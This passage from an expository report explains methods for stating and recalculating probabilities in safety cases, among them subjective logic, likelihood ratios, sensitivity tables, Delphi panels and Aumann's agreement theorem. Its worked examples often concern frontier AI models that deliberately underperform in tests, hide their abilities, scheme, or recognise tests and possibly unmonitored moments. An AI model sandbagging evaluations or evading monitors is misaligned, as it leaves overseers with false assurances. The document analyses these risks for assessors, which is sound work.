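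Software can do some of the updating. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) links claims to "safety performance indicators", which are measurements with a threshold. The term comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. In the paper's example, a component that detects traffic cones found 2,334 cones and missed 106 before deployment, a detection rate of about 95.7%. While the component runs in a simulator, a monitor checks each video frame and records a violation if the component misses too large a share of the nearby cones. After each batch of frames, the method updates confidence, which it expresses in subjective logic as separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

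Batches without violations raise confidence gradually, while violations lower it immediately. Adding new results to the old ones would make the method slow to react. For example, 20 misses in a row, added to 2,440 earlier results, would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.7% to 94.9%, even though something has probably gone badly wrong. Herd and colleagues therefore depart from ordinary Bayesian updating and convert belief directly into disbelief when violations occur. They also suggest that older data from slower indicators, such as accident rates, could count for less.

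This is sensible for an early warning, but it makes assessments harder to compare. An auditor who conditionalises on the same log will get a different figure, so the auditor and the original assessor both need to state how they updated. The method also assumes that the batches are independent, which is doubtful if several come from the same foggy afternoon. The simulator provides the true position of every cone, whereas a company monitoring an AI agent usually doesn't know which harmful actions its monitor missed.

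Gradual updating suits a claim like "the monitor catches 95% of attempted attacks", which one miss doesn't refute. But a single confirmed connection to the outside refutes the isolation assumption, and the company should then stop the tests instead of lowering its confidence by a few points.

### Can a list of conditions be complete?

One objection to writing assumptions down is that nobody can list every condition. Graydon reproduces a published argument about the insulin pump that even considers whether a commercial word processor might have corrupted the design document. If the word processor belongs on the list, the printer may belong there too. Even a list that detailed may omit the condition that eventually causes an accident, because nobody thought of it.

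The objection is right, but an incomplete list can still be useful. A word processor with no history of corrupting documents probably isn't doubtful enough to need a record. To cover omissions, the assessor can add the assumption that the list leaves out nothing serious and give it a probability. Bloomfield and Rushby do something similar when they divide an argument by hazard. They start with two hazards, add a third category for both occurring together, notice that the same hazard might also occur twice, and finally widen the third category to "everything else". A sideclaim states that the categories are complete and don't overlap. With 99% confidence in this sideclaim, their overall figure falls from 90.5% to 89.6%.

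Any such probability is a guess, but past reviews can improve it. DeepMind's researchers had raised only half of the reasons for doubt that outside reviewers later listed. Not all of the reasons they missed were serious, but an assessor who has seen such results should hesitate to claim 99% confidence in a list that no outsider has examined.

Bloomfield and Rushby set a higher standard for the logic of an argument. It should be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the assessment. That is a good aim for a review, but assessors can only consider information they can imagine, so they still need the estimate for whatever they have missed.

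Two assessments can be compared even if their lists of assumptions are incomplete. If neither assessor has thought of some danger, both may put the probability of safety too high, but usually for the same reason.

### Can a developer raise its figure by assuming more?

A developer can make its figure look better, without making anyone safer, by moving risks into the assumptions. In the invented record, confidence that the tests are harmless is 0.990 overall but 0.999 if the developer assumes isolation. In the example from Nešić and colleagues, turning all four implicit premises into assumptions would raise the result from 0.81 to 0.85.

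Definitions can also contain assumptions. Graydon's revised argument for the insulin pump defines "routine use" as use that follows the user's guide, which is reasonable for a medical device. An AI developer could similarly define "permitted use" as use that complies with its terms of service, and then claim that permitted use poses no unacceptable cyber risk. That claim would exclude almost all criminals. Graydon's rule of reading the definition into the claim helps here because it makes clear that the claim covers only users who comply with the terms, which few regulators would find reassuring.

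The developer gains much less from moving a condition into the assumptions if it has to report the conditional probability, the probability of the assumption and the overall probability together. For the test network, these are 0.999, 0.97 and 0.990. Assuming isolation lets the developer advertise 0.999, but it doesn't change the overall probability of 0.990. The developer could still exaggerate the 0.97, so someone without a stake in the result should estimate it too.

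Some assumptions legitimately pass responsibility to another party. The safety case for an aircraft can assume trained pilots because airlines have agreed to provide them and regulators check that they do. The robot manufacturer in Barrett and colleagues' study could not rely on oversight that existed only inside DeepMind. If nobody has accepted responsibility for an assumption, the developer should include the chance that it is false in its own risk estimate.

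A regulator could publish in advance a list of assumptions that developers may treat as true, and require a probability for every other assumption. The list might include the assumption that the power supply works, but not that users obey the law. Developers would still disagree about the probabilities, but none could get a lower risk estimate just by assuming more than its competitors.

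## What should an assessor report besides a single probability?

Suppose a developer, an auditor and a regulator assess the same model. They agree that the top-level claim C has a probability of 0.99 if the model did not deliberately underperform in its tests (assumption A), and 0.60 if it did. They disagree only about how likely A is.

| Assessor | Probability of A | Claim if A is true | Claim if A is false | Total |
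|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 97.05% |
| Auditor | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 91.2% |
| Regulator | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 79.5% |

The totals come from the law of total probability. From the last column alone, a board can tell that the assessors are up to 17.55 percentage points apart, but not why. The other columns show that they disagree only about A. Better safeguards could bring the totals closer together by raising the 0.60, but the assessors would still disagree about A. If someone established that the model did not hold back, and learned nothing else, all three would report 99%.

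Totals can also agree by coincidence. Suppose a second auditor is 95% sure of A, but gives the claim only 0.93 if A is true and 0.57 if it is false:

0.93 × 0.95 + 0.57 × 0.05 = 0.912.

Both auditors report 91.2%. If they then learn that A is true, the original auditor moves to 99% and the new one to 93%.

A report is therefore much more useful if a second assessor can replace one assumption and recalculate the result. This is possible when the report gives the three inputs rather than only the total. Several other formats are in use or have been proposed, and they differ considerably in how well they support such recalculation.

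### Likelihood ratios from the courtroom

A forensic scientist who examines a fibre shouldn't tell the jury the probability that the defendant is guilty, because that also depends on evidence the scientist hasn't heard. Many forensic scientists therefore report only a likelihood ratio and leave the prior to the jury. An AI evaluator could do the same by reporting that a low score is five times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. Assessors with priors of 3% and 30% could both use that ratio.

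However, a likelihood ratio contains assumptions of its own. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, point out that "not guilty" usually covers many scenarios, and that the ratio depends on how much weight each one gets. "Dangerous" has the same problem. In an invented example, a safe model scores low with probability 0.9. So does a dangerous model that holds back, but a dangerous model that does its best scores low with probability only 0.1. A developer who thinks that one dangerous model in ten would hold back gets a ratio of

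0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 5.

An auditor who thinks that half of them would hold back gets

0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.8.

The auditor can't correct the 5 if the developer publishes nothing else, but can do so in a minute if the developer also publishes the probability it estimated for each scenario and the weight it gave each one.

Lund and Iyer, who are statisticians at the American standards institute NIST, argue that Bayesian decision theory gives nobody a reason to adopt an expert's ratio as their own. They want experts to show the range of ratios that a reader could reach under several sets of assumptions, from weak to strong. They call the sets a "lattice of assumptions" and the resulting ranges an "uncertainty pyramid". For the invented example, a small one looks like this:

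| What the reader accepts | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how often a dangerous model would hold back | 1 to 9 |
| It would hold back at most half the time | 1.8 to 9 |
| It would hold back at most one time in ten | 5 to 9 |

A reader who accepts only the first line learns that the score might be worthless as evidence.

Eleven forensic scientists and statisticians disputed Lund and Iyer's argument in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”* (Gittelson, Berger and colleagues, 2018). They called it a straw man because, in their view, nobody recommends that jurors simply adopt the expert's ratio. They said the expert should present the ratio and explain how she built it and what she based it on, and the jurors may then accept, reject or modify it. They also doubted that a range of ratios from different statistical models captures most of the uncertainty, because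 other choices often matter more. They worried about the practical consequences as well, because someone had used Lund and Iyer's argument in an Australian case 11 days after it appeared.

The two sides want fairly similar reports. But Gittelson and colleagues rely on cross-examination, in which a lawyer can ask the expert what she assumed. A board reading a safety case may have nobody to question, so the assessor has to explain the assumptions in the document.

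How prominently an assessor should report a background assumption depends on whether readers dispute it. If a suspect admits having been at the crime scene, a fibre examiner can mention this once, but if the suspect denies it, the examiner needs to state clearly whether the likelihood ratio assumes it. Similarly, an AI evaluator can mention the model's version in passing, but should put "assuming that the model did not hold back" next to the ratio.

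European guidance also lets forensic examiners translate the likelihood ratio into words. Lund and Iyer point out that nobody can multiply prior odds by a verbal expression. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case graded the evidence as "moderate" or "weak", so their readers can't multiply prior odds by those grades either.

### How surprising would it have been?

Assessors don't always commit to their probabilities before they see a result, and afterwards it is hard to judge how surprising the result would have been. Before a test, an auditor might have given a dangerous model a 0.2 chance of a low score. After seeing a low score, the auditor easily thinks of reasons for it (the prompts were short, a tool crashed twice), and 0.5 seems right. If a safe model would score low with probability 0.9, this change reduces the likelihood ratio in favor of safety from 4.5 to 1.8.

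The change to 0.5 may be justified if the auditor learned from the logs that a tool crashed, but it may be hindsight if the auditor only thought harder about what could go wrong. An assessor could report both the figure written down beforehand and the revised one, with the reason for the revision. If nobody wrote down a figure, a colleague who hasn't seen the score can estimate one from the test plan.

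How precisely an assessor states a result also affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose a safe model solves each of ten hacking exercises with probability 0.1, a dangerous one does so with probability 0.5, and the exercises are independent. The model being tested solves one. The result "it solved one of ten" is about 40 times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one. "It solved fewer than four" is also true, but is only 5.7 times as probable. The exact count is better evidence because it leaves less out, and an assessor who reports it lets others work out the weaker version.

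Test data can replace some of this guesswork. In forensic black-box studies, researchers give examiners constructed cases whose answers only the researchers know, and count the examiners' errors. AI developers could similarly train models to hide an ability and give assessors the models' test results. But Lund and Iyer warn that the choice of which models to include is also subjective.

### Sensitivity tables

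A sensitivity table shows how the result changes with the assumptions. The table below holds the agreed 0.99 fixed and varies the other two inputs.

| Probability of A | Claim is 0.30 if A is false | Claim is 0.60 if A is false | Claim is 0.90 if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95.6% | 97.1% | 98.6% |
| 0.80 | 85.2% | 91.2% | 97.2% |
| 0.50 | 64.5% | 79.5% | 94.5% |

The developer, who is 95% sure of A, hardly needs to care how well the safeguards would work if the model had held back, but for the regulator this makes a difference of 30 points. A table that varied one input at a time, starting from the developer's figures, would show a range of only three points for the safeguards, and the regulator might wrongly conclude that they didn't matter.

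The assessor can also calculate where the decision changes. If the board requires 90% and accepts the 0.60, the probability of A has to be at least

(0.90 − 0.60) / (0.99 − 0.60) = 0.77.

The board then only has to decide whether A is more probable than that, which is easier than choosing between 0.80 and 0.95.

Engineers use sensitivity analysis mainly to decide where to do more work. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, give the example of an algorithm with two pieces of evidence. The engineers are 90% confident in the test results, but these provide only 17% support for the claim that the algorithm is correct. They are 50% confident in an unchecked mathematical proof, which would establish the claim if it were right. If the two count as independent and nothing else supports the claim, confidence is

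1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.58.

Becoming certain of the test results would raise this only to 0.585, while becoming 90% confident in the proof after an expert checks it would raise the figure to 0.92.

An ordinary sensitivity analysis changes one box in the argument at a time, so it misses anything that affects several boxes. The three engineers began their work after a team issued a safety case and then found that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. Every test that used the equipment was suspect, but the argument diagram didn't show which tests those were. The engineers therefore took a safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence, and labelled the evidence with details such as who produced it, who approved it and when.

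A program then looked for suspicious patterns and found that an approver called Jane Green had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after an engineer submitted it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and doubting her approvals reduced confidence in the top-level claim by 67.68%. The company should check her reviews before it relies on the case, though these findings don't show that the reviews were poor.

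Hobbs and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper against reporting 73.3662625% when "about 75%" would be more honest, so "about two thirds" might have been better here. A second assessor would also want to know how much the program lowered confidence in each of her reports, since a milder doubt would have had a smaller effect. Hobbs and colleagues admit that adding the labels by hand was tedious and that the list of things worth labelling could be endless.

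A sensitivity table lets a second assessor replace an assumption with their own, provided that the table includes their value or the formula is given with it. But the table covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to vary, and it doesn't show which row is most likely to be right.

### Intervals

An assessor who doesn't want to guess the 0.60 can report the worst and best cases as an interval. The developer's interval is 94.1% to 99.1%, the auditor's is 79.2% to 99.2%, and the regulator's is 49.5% to 99.5%. All three could truthfully say "up to 99%", so a summary should never quote the upper end alone.

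When only one assumption is doubtful, a reader who knows how the auditor built the interval can recover the numbers behind it. The interval's width, 0.20, is the probability that A is false, and dividing the lower end by 0.80 gives back the 0.99. The reader can't do this with two doubtful assumptions, because they can't tell how much of the width comes from each.

Intervals can also mean different things. Suppose the auditor thinks the claim's probability if A is false is plausibly between 0.30 and 0.90. The total probability is then between 85.2% and 97.2%. This interval is narrower than the previous one, though the auditor's opinions are the same, because it also uses the auditor's judgment of what is plausible. The wider interval follows from the stated inputs and the rules of probability alone. Assessors should state which kind they are reporting.

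An assessor who combines intervals must either assume how the claims depend on each other or state explicitly that they make no such assumption. Suppose two claims must both hold, and their probabilities lie between 0.90 and 0.95 and between 0.80 and 0.90. If the claims are independent, the probability of both is between 0.72 and 0.855. If nobody knows how they are related, it is between 0.70 and 0.90. The 0.70 comes from the sum-of-doubts formula, which Bloomfield and Rushby identify as the Fréchet lower bound. As more claims are added, the limits soon become too wide to be useful. For ten claims, each with a probability between 0.95 and 0.97, the probability that all are true could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.97.

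Some Bayesians think it makes no sense to put an interval around a subjective probability, because the number already takes the assessor's uncertainty into account. This is reasonable for the assessor's own decision, since an auditor who thinks 0.30 and 0.90 are equally likely can use their average, 0.60, and get the right overall probability. But a reader who knows more about the safeguards, and is sure the value is close to 0.90, needs to know that the 0.60 was an average of two very different possibilities.

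### How much does the assessor know?

Two assessors can both give A a probability of 0.80, one after months of experiments and the other after an afternoon's reading. Some risk researchers therefore want assessors to also judge how strong the knowledge behind the number is. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) takes four criteria for this from earlier work by Terje Aven, Roger Flage and others. Knowledge counts as strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, experts broadly agree, there is enough reliable data, and people understand the phenomena well enough to predict them with models.

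They adapted these criteria to the claims in a safety case. The evidence must point consistently in one direction, and somebody must have actively looked for evidence against the claim. The interpretation of the evidence must be uncontroversial. The source must have no conflicts of interest, or a trusted party with none must have verified the evidence. The method must be accepted, or independent experts must have examined it. A developer's unaudited tests of its own model would therefore fail the conflict-of-interest requirement, no matter how well its staff ran them.

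Hafver and colleagues, most of whom work for the Norwegian assurance company DNV, go further and replace the probabilities with three labels, "true", "false" and "uncertain". An assessor may label a claim true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong. An assessor may also treat a claim as an assumption if somebody can enforce it, or can detect when it fails and respond. If the justification for a step in the argument is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, regardless of the other evidence.

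Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. The tool did as well as human experts on the same photographs, and the knowledge behind that result is strong. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person. Nobody has ruled this out, so it is uncertain whether the tool is as good as an expert's in-person inspection.

A second assessor can partly recalculate this kind of result. If a new study showed that experts do no better in person, the assessor could change one label and follow the effect up to the top of the argument. But the labels don't show differences of degree. A safety case with one small remaining doubt and a case with fifty serious ones are both labelled "uncertain". Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think nobody should accept an argument that still contains uncertainties. This standard would be very strict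 for frontier AI, since experts rarely agree about matters such as whether a model is hiding its abilities.

They also give a probabilistic version of their rule, for readers who want to see which doubts matter most. If the argument from the subclaims has probability 0.8 and its justification 0.9, the conclusion gets

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.77.

The 0.5 stands for complete ignorance when the justification fails. They warn against using this version because it suggests more precision than the knowledge supports. The 0.5 is also unsuitable for many safety claims, because an assessor certain that the justification had failed would still be 50% confident that the system was safe.

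Strength-of-knowledge ratings are most useful when reported next to the numbers. A second assessor can then use them to see which value to question first, although they don't provide a replacement for the 0.80.

### Subjective logic

Subjective logic, the framework that Herd and Heinemann used for their traffic-cone detector, tries to put the number and the amount of evidence behind it into a single statement. An opinion about a claim has four parts. Belief (b) is the support for the claim, disbelief (d) is the support against it, and uncertainty (u) is what remains uncommitted. These three add up to 1. The base rate (a) is the probability that the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, and is often set to 0.5. The projected probability, which is the ordinary probability that the opinion amounts to, is

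b + a × u.

Suppose a monitor catches seven of eight simulated attacks. The usual formulas add a fixed weight of 2 to the number of observations, so that a small sample leaves more uncertainty. Here the total is 10, which gives

b = 7/10, d = 1/10, u = 2/10,

and with a base rate of 0.5 the projected probability that it will catch the next attack is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.80. A second monitor catches 79 of 98 attacks. Its opinion is b = 0.79, d = 0.19 and u = 0.02, and the projected probability is again 0.80. If each monitor misses the next two attacks, the first falls to 0.67 and the second only to 0.78. A report that gave just the two figures of 80% would not have prepared anyone for this.

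The base rate is also an assumption. With a base rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first monitor's projected probability would have been 0.72 from the start. The base rate hardly affects the second monitor's projected probability.

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, extend the method from single claims to a whole argument. The assessor gives an opinion on every claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and two more on every link between them, one for the conclusion if the premise is true and one if it is false. Rules specify how to combine these opinions. The assessor can keep an assumption A as a visible condition and pass "the claim, given A" up the argument. Or the assessor can "consume" the assumption, using subjective logic's version of the total-probability calculation, and mark it as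 consumed so that nobody discounts for it twice.

In their worked example, belief in the evidence ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, and the top-level claim gets belief 0.74, disbelief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.21. Even complete belief in all the evidence would raise belief in the claim only to 0.86, because the links between the steps are slightly uncertain too. The opinion is the same before and after the assessor takes the assumption into account, as one would expect if the assumption were treated as certain. They vary the assumption separately and find that doubting it lowers confidence in the claim. The results table omits the base rates, so a reader would have to supply one to calculate the top-level claim's probability, which would be 84.5% with a base rate of 0.5 and 76.1% with a base rate of 0.1.

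### Objections to subjective logic

Hafver and colleagues (2025) summarise the criticisms of probability-based methods, including subjective logic, without taking a side on each method. Critics find it unclear what the numbers mean and have produced examples where the results seem inconsistent. Hafver and colleagues add that readers also need a qualitative judgment, because a number doesn't show how someone arrived at it. Subjective logic partly addresses this, because its uncertainty value, u, shows how much evidence there is. But u doesn't show whether that evidence came from a good test or from someone with a commercial interest.

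Most of the criticism comes from Graydon and Holloway, who examined an earlier use of subjective logic by Duan and four co-authors. In that example, the top-level claim is that engineers have eliminated all causes of excessive radiation in an airport X-ray machine. Graydon and Holloway supposed that a mathematical analysis strongly supports the software but that a test of it fails. Belief and disbelief in the software are then both 0.49, yet belief in the top-level claim is still 0.90. Adding a fairly weak inspection of the code raises that belief to 0.91.

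This result arises because the original example treats working software and a working safety timer as alternatives, either of which would be enough. If both had to work, belief would be only about 0.4. Subjective logic doesn't require that choice, and Herd and colleagues make it easier to spot by requiring the assessor to classify each step as needing all its premises or only one. Still, a reader who saw only the final opinion, with its belief of 0.90 and very little uncertainty, would have no reason to suspect that a test had failed.

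Graydon and Holloway also tried to recalculate the original example, and at first could not. One opinion in it has belief 0.70, disbelief 0.20 and uncertainty 0.10. The current formulas turn this into a probability of 75%, but Duan and colleagues had used an older version that gives 73%, and a misprinted value in their table implied 80%. Graydon and Holloway learned this only by writing to Duan and colleagues. An opinion in this format therefore passes the test only if the report also gives the base rate and the formulas.

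Bloomfield and Rushby object for a different reason. They think methods of this kind try to judge at the same time whether an argument is logical, whether it survives challenge and how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, assessors resolve the evidence against a claim before they calculate anything, so they should no longer need to record disbelief. This step would have caught the failed X-ray test. It helps less when two competent assessors have examined the same counterevidence and still disagree, because one of them will then want to record some disbelief.

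Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that several of their rules require independent evidence, which is often missing when different measurements use the same dataset or AI model. They add that larger arguments require more opinions from experts, and practitioners already complain about the effort that quantitative methods take.

### A report that someone else can recalculate

None of the formats requires the assessor to give up the single probability. In the opening example, the auditor could write:

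"We are 91% confident in the claim. This assumes an 80% chance that the model did not hold back, which we base on two short experiments. Our confidence would be 99% if we were sure it did not hold back, and 60% if we were sure it did. The 60% is a rough estimate. Anything from 30% to 90% seems plausible to us, which would put our overall confidence between 85% and 97%."

This is short enough for a board summary, and the regulator can replace the 80% with 50% and redo the calculation by hand. If the auditor kept a record for the assumption, it would already contain all the figures.

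The method becomes harder with more assumptions. Two assumptions can be true or false in four combinations, and the claim may have a different probability in each. Five assumptions have 32 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. A report can realistically cover only the few assumptions that make the most difference. For the rest, the assessor can publish the calculation as a spreadsheet or a network that others can change.

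An assessor should also state which inputs can safely be changed separately and which should be changed together. Suppose a regulator sees signs that the model recognises tests, and therefore lowers the probability that it did not hold back during testing. A model that recognises tests might also recognise when nobody is monitoring it, so the regulator should probably lower the probability that monitoring will work as well. A spreadsheet that treats the two probabilities as independent will leave the second unchanged.

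## Can a group of assessors reach comparable probabilities?

If an auditor publishes the inputs to a probability, a regulator can change one and redo the calculation. The two could also share their estimates and reasons and try to agree on one probability. Under certain conditions, rational people who do this must eventually agree. A developer and its regulator seldom meet those conditions, so groups of assessors usually rely on a procedure such as the Delphi method. Some researchers have recently tried using panels of language models in the role of the experts.

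### The agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for a claim are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal. This holds even if they have seen quite different evidence. "Common knowledge" means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

For the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that the developer assigns the claim a probability of 90% and the regulator assigns it 70%. The developer's private information divides the possibilities left open by their common knowledge into groups. The developer must assign the claim 90% in every group, or the 90% would not be common knowledge, so the claim's probability over all these possibilities is also 90%. The same reasoning about the regulator's information gives 70%. But two people with the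 same prior must assign the claim the same probability over the same set of possibilities, so the two figures must be equal.

Knowing each other's figures is not enough to make assessors agree, as one of Aumann's examples shows. To adapt it to safety, suppose a system has one of four equally probable configurations and is safe in configurations 1 and 4. It is in configuration 1. The developer knows only that it is in 1 or 2, and puts the probability that it is safe at 1/2. The regulator knows only that it isn't in 4, and puts the probability at 1/3. Each could have worked out the other's figure in advance, yet the figures differ.

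The developer and the regulator will agree if they keep telling each other their probabilities. Once the regulator has said 1/3, both know that the configuration is not 4. If it were 3, the developer would have known that it was 3 or 4, and would now lower its probability to 0. The developer instead repeats 1/2, so the regulator rules out configuration 3 and also moves to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such an exchange always ends in agreement if the two share a prior and each could have received only finitely many pieces of information. Agreement may take many rounds, and both may repeat the same conflicting figures until the last step, which would look like stubbornness to an observer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) later showed that any finite conversation is rational in some context, so a list of the figures exchanged can't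 show whether the two reasoned well.

The agreed figure can also be worse than the one they would have reached by sharing their evidence. Suppose a monitor works if its version matches the model's and fails otherwise, and each is equally likely to be version 1 or 2. The developer knows the model's version and the auditor knows the monitor's. Both say 50%, and repeating their figures would never change them, but if they told each other the versions, both would say 0% or 100%. According to Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, such cases are rare. Usually each piece of evidence leads to a slightly different figure, so the other assessor can infer the evidence from the figure. But assessors who round to the nearest 5% lose much of this benefit.

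### Developers and regulators

The first condition is a common prior. Aumann describes John Harsanyi's view that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann concedes that his own theorem might count against this view, because people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. They may, however, suspect each other of systematic bias. The two assessors who started at 3% and 30% for scheming had read the same research. If Harsanyi is right, at least one of them made a mistake, but neither can show which of them did.

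The theorem also requires trust. Two people can make their probabilities common knowledge by telling each other, but only if each believes the other. A developer benefits from a high probability, so a regulator may discount it, and a developer who expects the discount may exaggerate to make up for it.

Each assessor must also know what the other could have found out. Aumann imagines two people who start with no idea of a coin's bias and toss it in private. Someone who sees one head puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and so does someone who sees three heads and a tail. Suppose one person says 2/3 and the other says 1/3. If each tossed the coin once, they should agree on 1/2. If the 2/3 comes from one toss and the 1/3 from four, together they have seen two heads and three tails, and they should agree on 3/7, or about 43%. When a developer gives a regulator a probability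 of 95%, the regulator often doesn't know whether it is based on three tests or three hundred.

The theorem is still useful for finding out why assessors disagree. If two assessors have judged the same claim, exchanged all their evidence and still disagree, they should check whether they have different priors, distrust each other, or have made a mistake in reasoning.

### When two assessors both report 90%

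Suppose two assessors both start at 50% and both reach 90%. Their odds have gone from 1 to 9, so each found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. If they read the same test report, a board that combines their judgments should stay at 90%. If their evidence was independent, the odds are

1 × 9 × 9 = 81,

or 98.8%. Many real cases fall in between. If both read one report with a ratio of 3, and each also found separate evidence with a ratio of 3, the combined odds are 27, or 96.4%.

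The combined probability also depends on where the assessors started. Two assessors who began at 95% and fell to 90% on independent evidence have each found a reason for doubt. Their combined odds are 19 × (9/19)² = 4.3, a probability of 81%.

Averaging would give 90% in all of these cases. It is reasonable when the assessors have read the same material and differ mainly in judgment, but it wastes independent evidence. Multiplying the likelihood ratios uses that evidence but double-counts anything the assessors share. Neither method works if the two figures rest on different background conditions.

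Barrett and colleagues, in their study of confidence in AI safety cases, give a formula for what a second piece of evidence adds. It multiplies the probability of the claim by

P(E₂ | C, E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁).

The second piece of evidence raises the probability of the claim most when it is unlikely given the first piece alone but likely given both the first piece and the claim. In the independent example, suppose each assessor's evidence has a probability of 0.9 if the system is safe and 0.1 if it is dangerous. After the first piece, the probability that the system is safe is 90%, and the probability of seeing the second piece is 0.82. The second piece therefore multiplies the probability of safety by 0.9 / 0.82 = 1.10, raising it to 98.8%. If the second piece is only a copy of the first, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 90%.

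Barrett and colleagues apply this to two ways of detecting new cyberattacks: scanning chat groups on the dark web and pooling reports from companies' security teams. The second adds little if it mostly finds the same attacks as the first. An assessor has to look at which attacks each method found, because the two detection rates don't show how much the methods overlap.

### Judging alone, then together

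Structured elicitation is a family of procedures for getting probabilities from a group. The organiser first fixes the claim and the conditions. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely an attacker with AI help was to complete each step of a ransomware attack. The experts had to assume that the attacker had completed the previous step and that the AI could solve a particular benchmark task.

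Next, the experts judge alone and write down their reasons, before a confident colleague can sway them. They then see each other's figures and reasons, and judge again. The organiser combines the second set of figures.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the experts' answers between rounds. A variant called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets the experts talk to each other. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts IDEA for AI. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The process is slow; Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months.

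A vague question can make all the later steps unreliable. In *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system*, experts estimated how much water it would take to breach at least one river dike. Their estimates gave plausible yearly failure probabilities, between 1 in 30 and 1 in 17,000. When they instead had to correct the results of an existing model, without clear reference values, most of the probabilities were implausibly high.

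Roger Cooke's method, which the Dutch study used, gives experts different weights. The organiser first asks "seed" questions whose answers only the organiser knows. Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions with ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. About 19 of the ranges should contain it. If only 12 do, the expert is overconfident and gets less weight on the real question.

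*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) recounts a long dispute about weighting experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser already knows. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that seed questions mostly reward skill at describing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about the subject could outrank a real expert. Cooke replies that the weights should measure this skill, called calibration, and that it carries over to the real question. For AI, an organiser could use unpublished benchmark scores as seeds. Someone who predicts these well may still be poor at judging whether a model is hiding its abilities, and there are few questions with known answers for testing that judgement.

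Rae and Alexander think structured methods improve expert judgment, but they found no evidence that complicated ways of combining experts' judgments work better than simple ones. They consider it plausible that experts deserve special trust only on questions about well-understood, local causes. If so, experts would deserve more trust on how a firewall fails than on whether a model is scheming.

### Experiments with safety experts

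In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) gave 12 safety experts from several European countries a case study of a nuclear safety system and asked how often it would fail when needed. The experts gave judgments in four phases: after a 20-minute presentation, after asking individually for more information, after seeing everything the others had received, and after a Delphi discussion.

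The design is clever because everyone gets the same evidence in the third phase, before hearing each other's arguments. Changes in their judgments during the third phase would therefore come mainly from the evidence, and changes during the fourth from discussion. The text gives no figures for either. Bloomfield and colleagues mainly wanted to show that experts' beliefs about failure rates are skewed, with a long tail toward high failure rates.

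Three of the twelve experts were "doubters" who gave the system a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail on fewer than one in 100 demands. But their average probability of failure was about one in 100, because they gave some of the remaining 10% to much higher failure rates.

With such a split, the way the organiser combines the answers can matter more than the discussion. If the doubters' average had been 0.5 (an invented figure), the mean for all 12 would have been

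0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.13,

while the median expert would still have been near 0.01. Reporting the two groups separately would be more informative than either number.

Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked two panels of cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker was to develop working malware with help from increasingly capable AI models. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' answers to the same questions differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. If that gap is typical, a developer's panel might estimate 75% and a regulator's 60% only because the panels had different members.

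For their later ransomware study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine took part. The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert seems to have overlooked the starting figure in the briefing and gave an answer three times lower. Experts might be expected to give wider ranges when their answers are further from the group's average. The correlation between range width and distance from the average was as high as 0.8 for some experts, but only 0.08 for one.

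Lorenz and Fritz also measured how far apart the ransomware experts' estimates were before and after the discussion. On their scale, the spread fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55. The estimates remained well apart, and nobody knows whether they became more accurate.

### Fifty experts, one language model

Barrett and colleagues wanted reproducible probabilities for individual claims in a safety case, so they replaced the human experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist, regulatory policy analyst or technology futurist, and used ten of the roles twice.

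Each copy received a description of the question and, after the first round, a summary of earlier answers, and gave a probability from 0 to 100%. Barrett and colleagues set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to a high value of 1.5. At 0 the answers were too similar, and at 2 they were useless. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 points, or after five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that favoured experts whose answers changed least between rounds. This weighting penalises an expert who changes its answer in response to a good argument.

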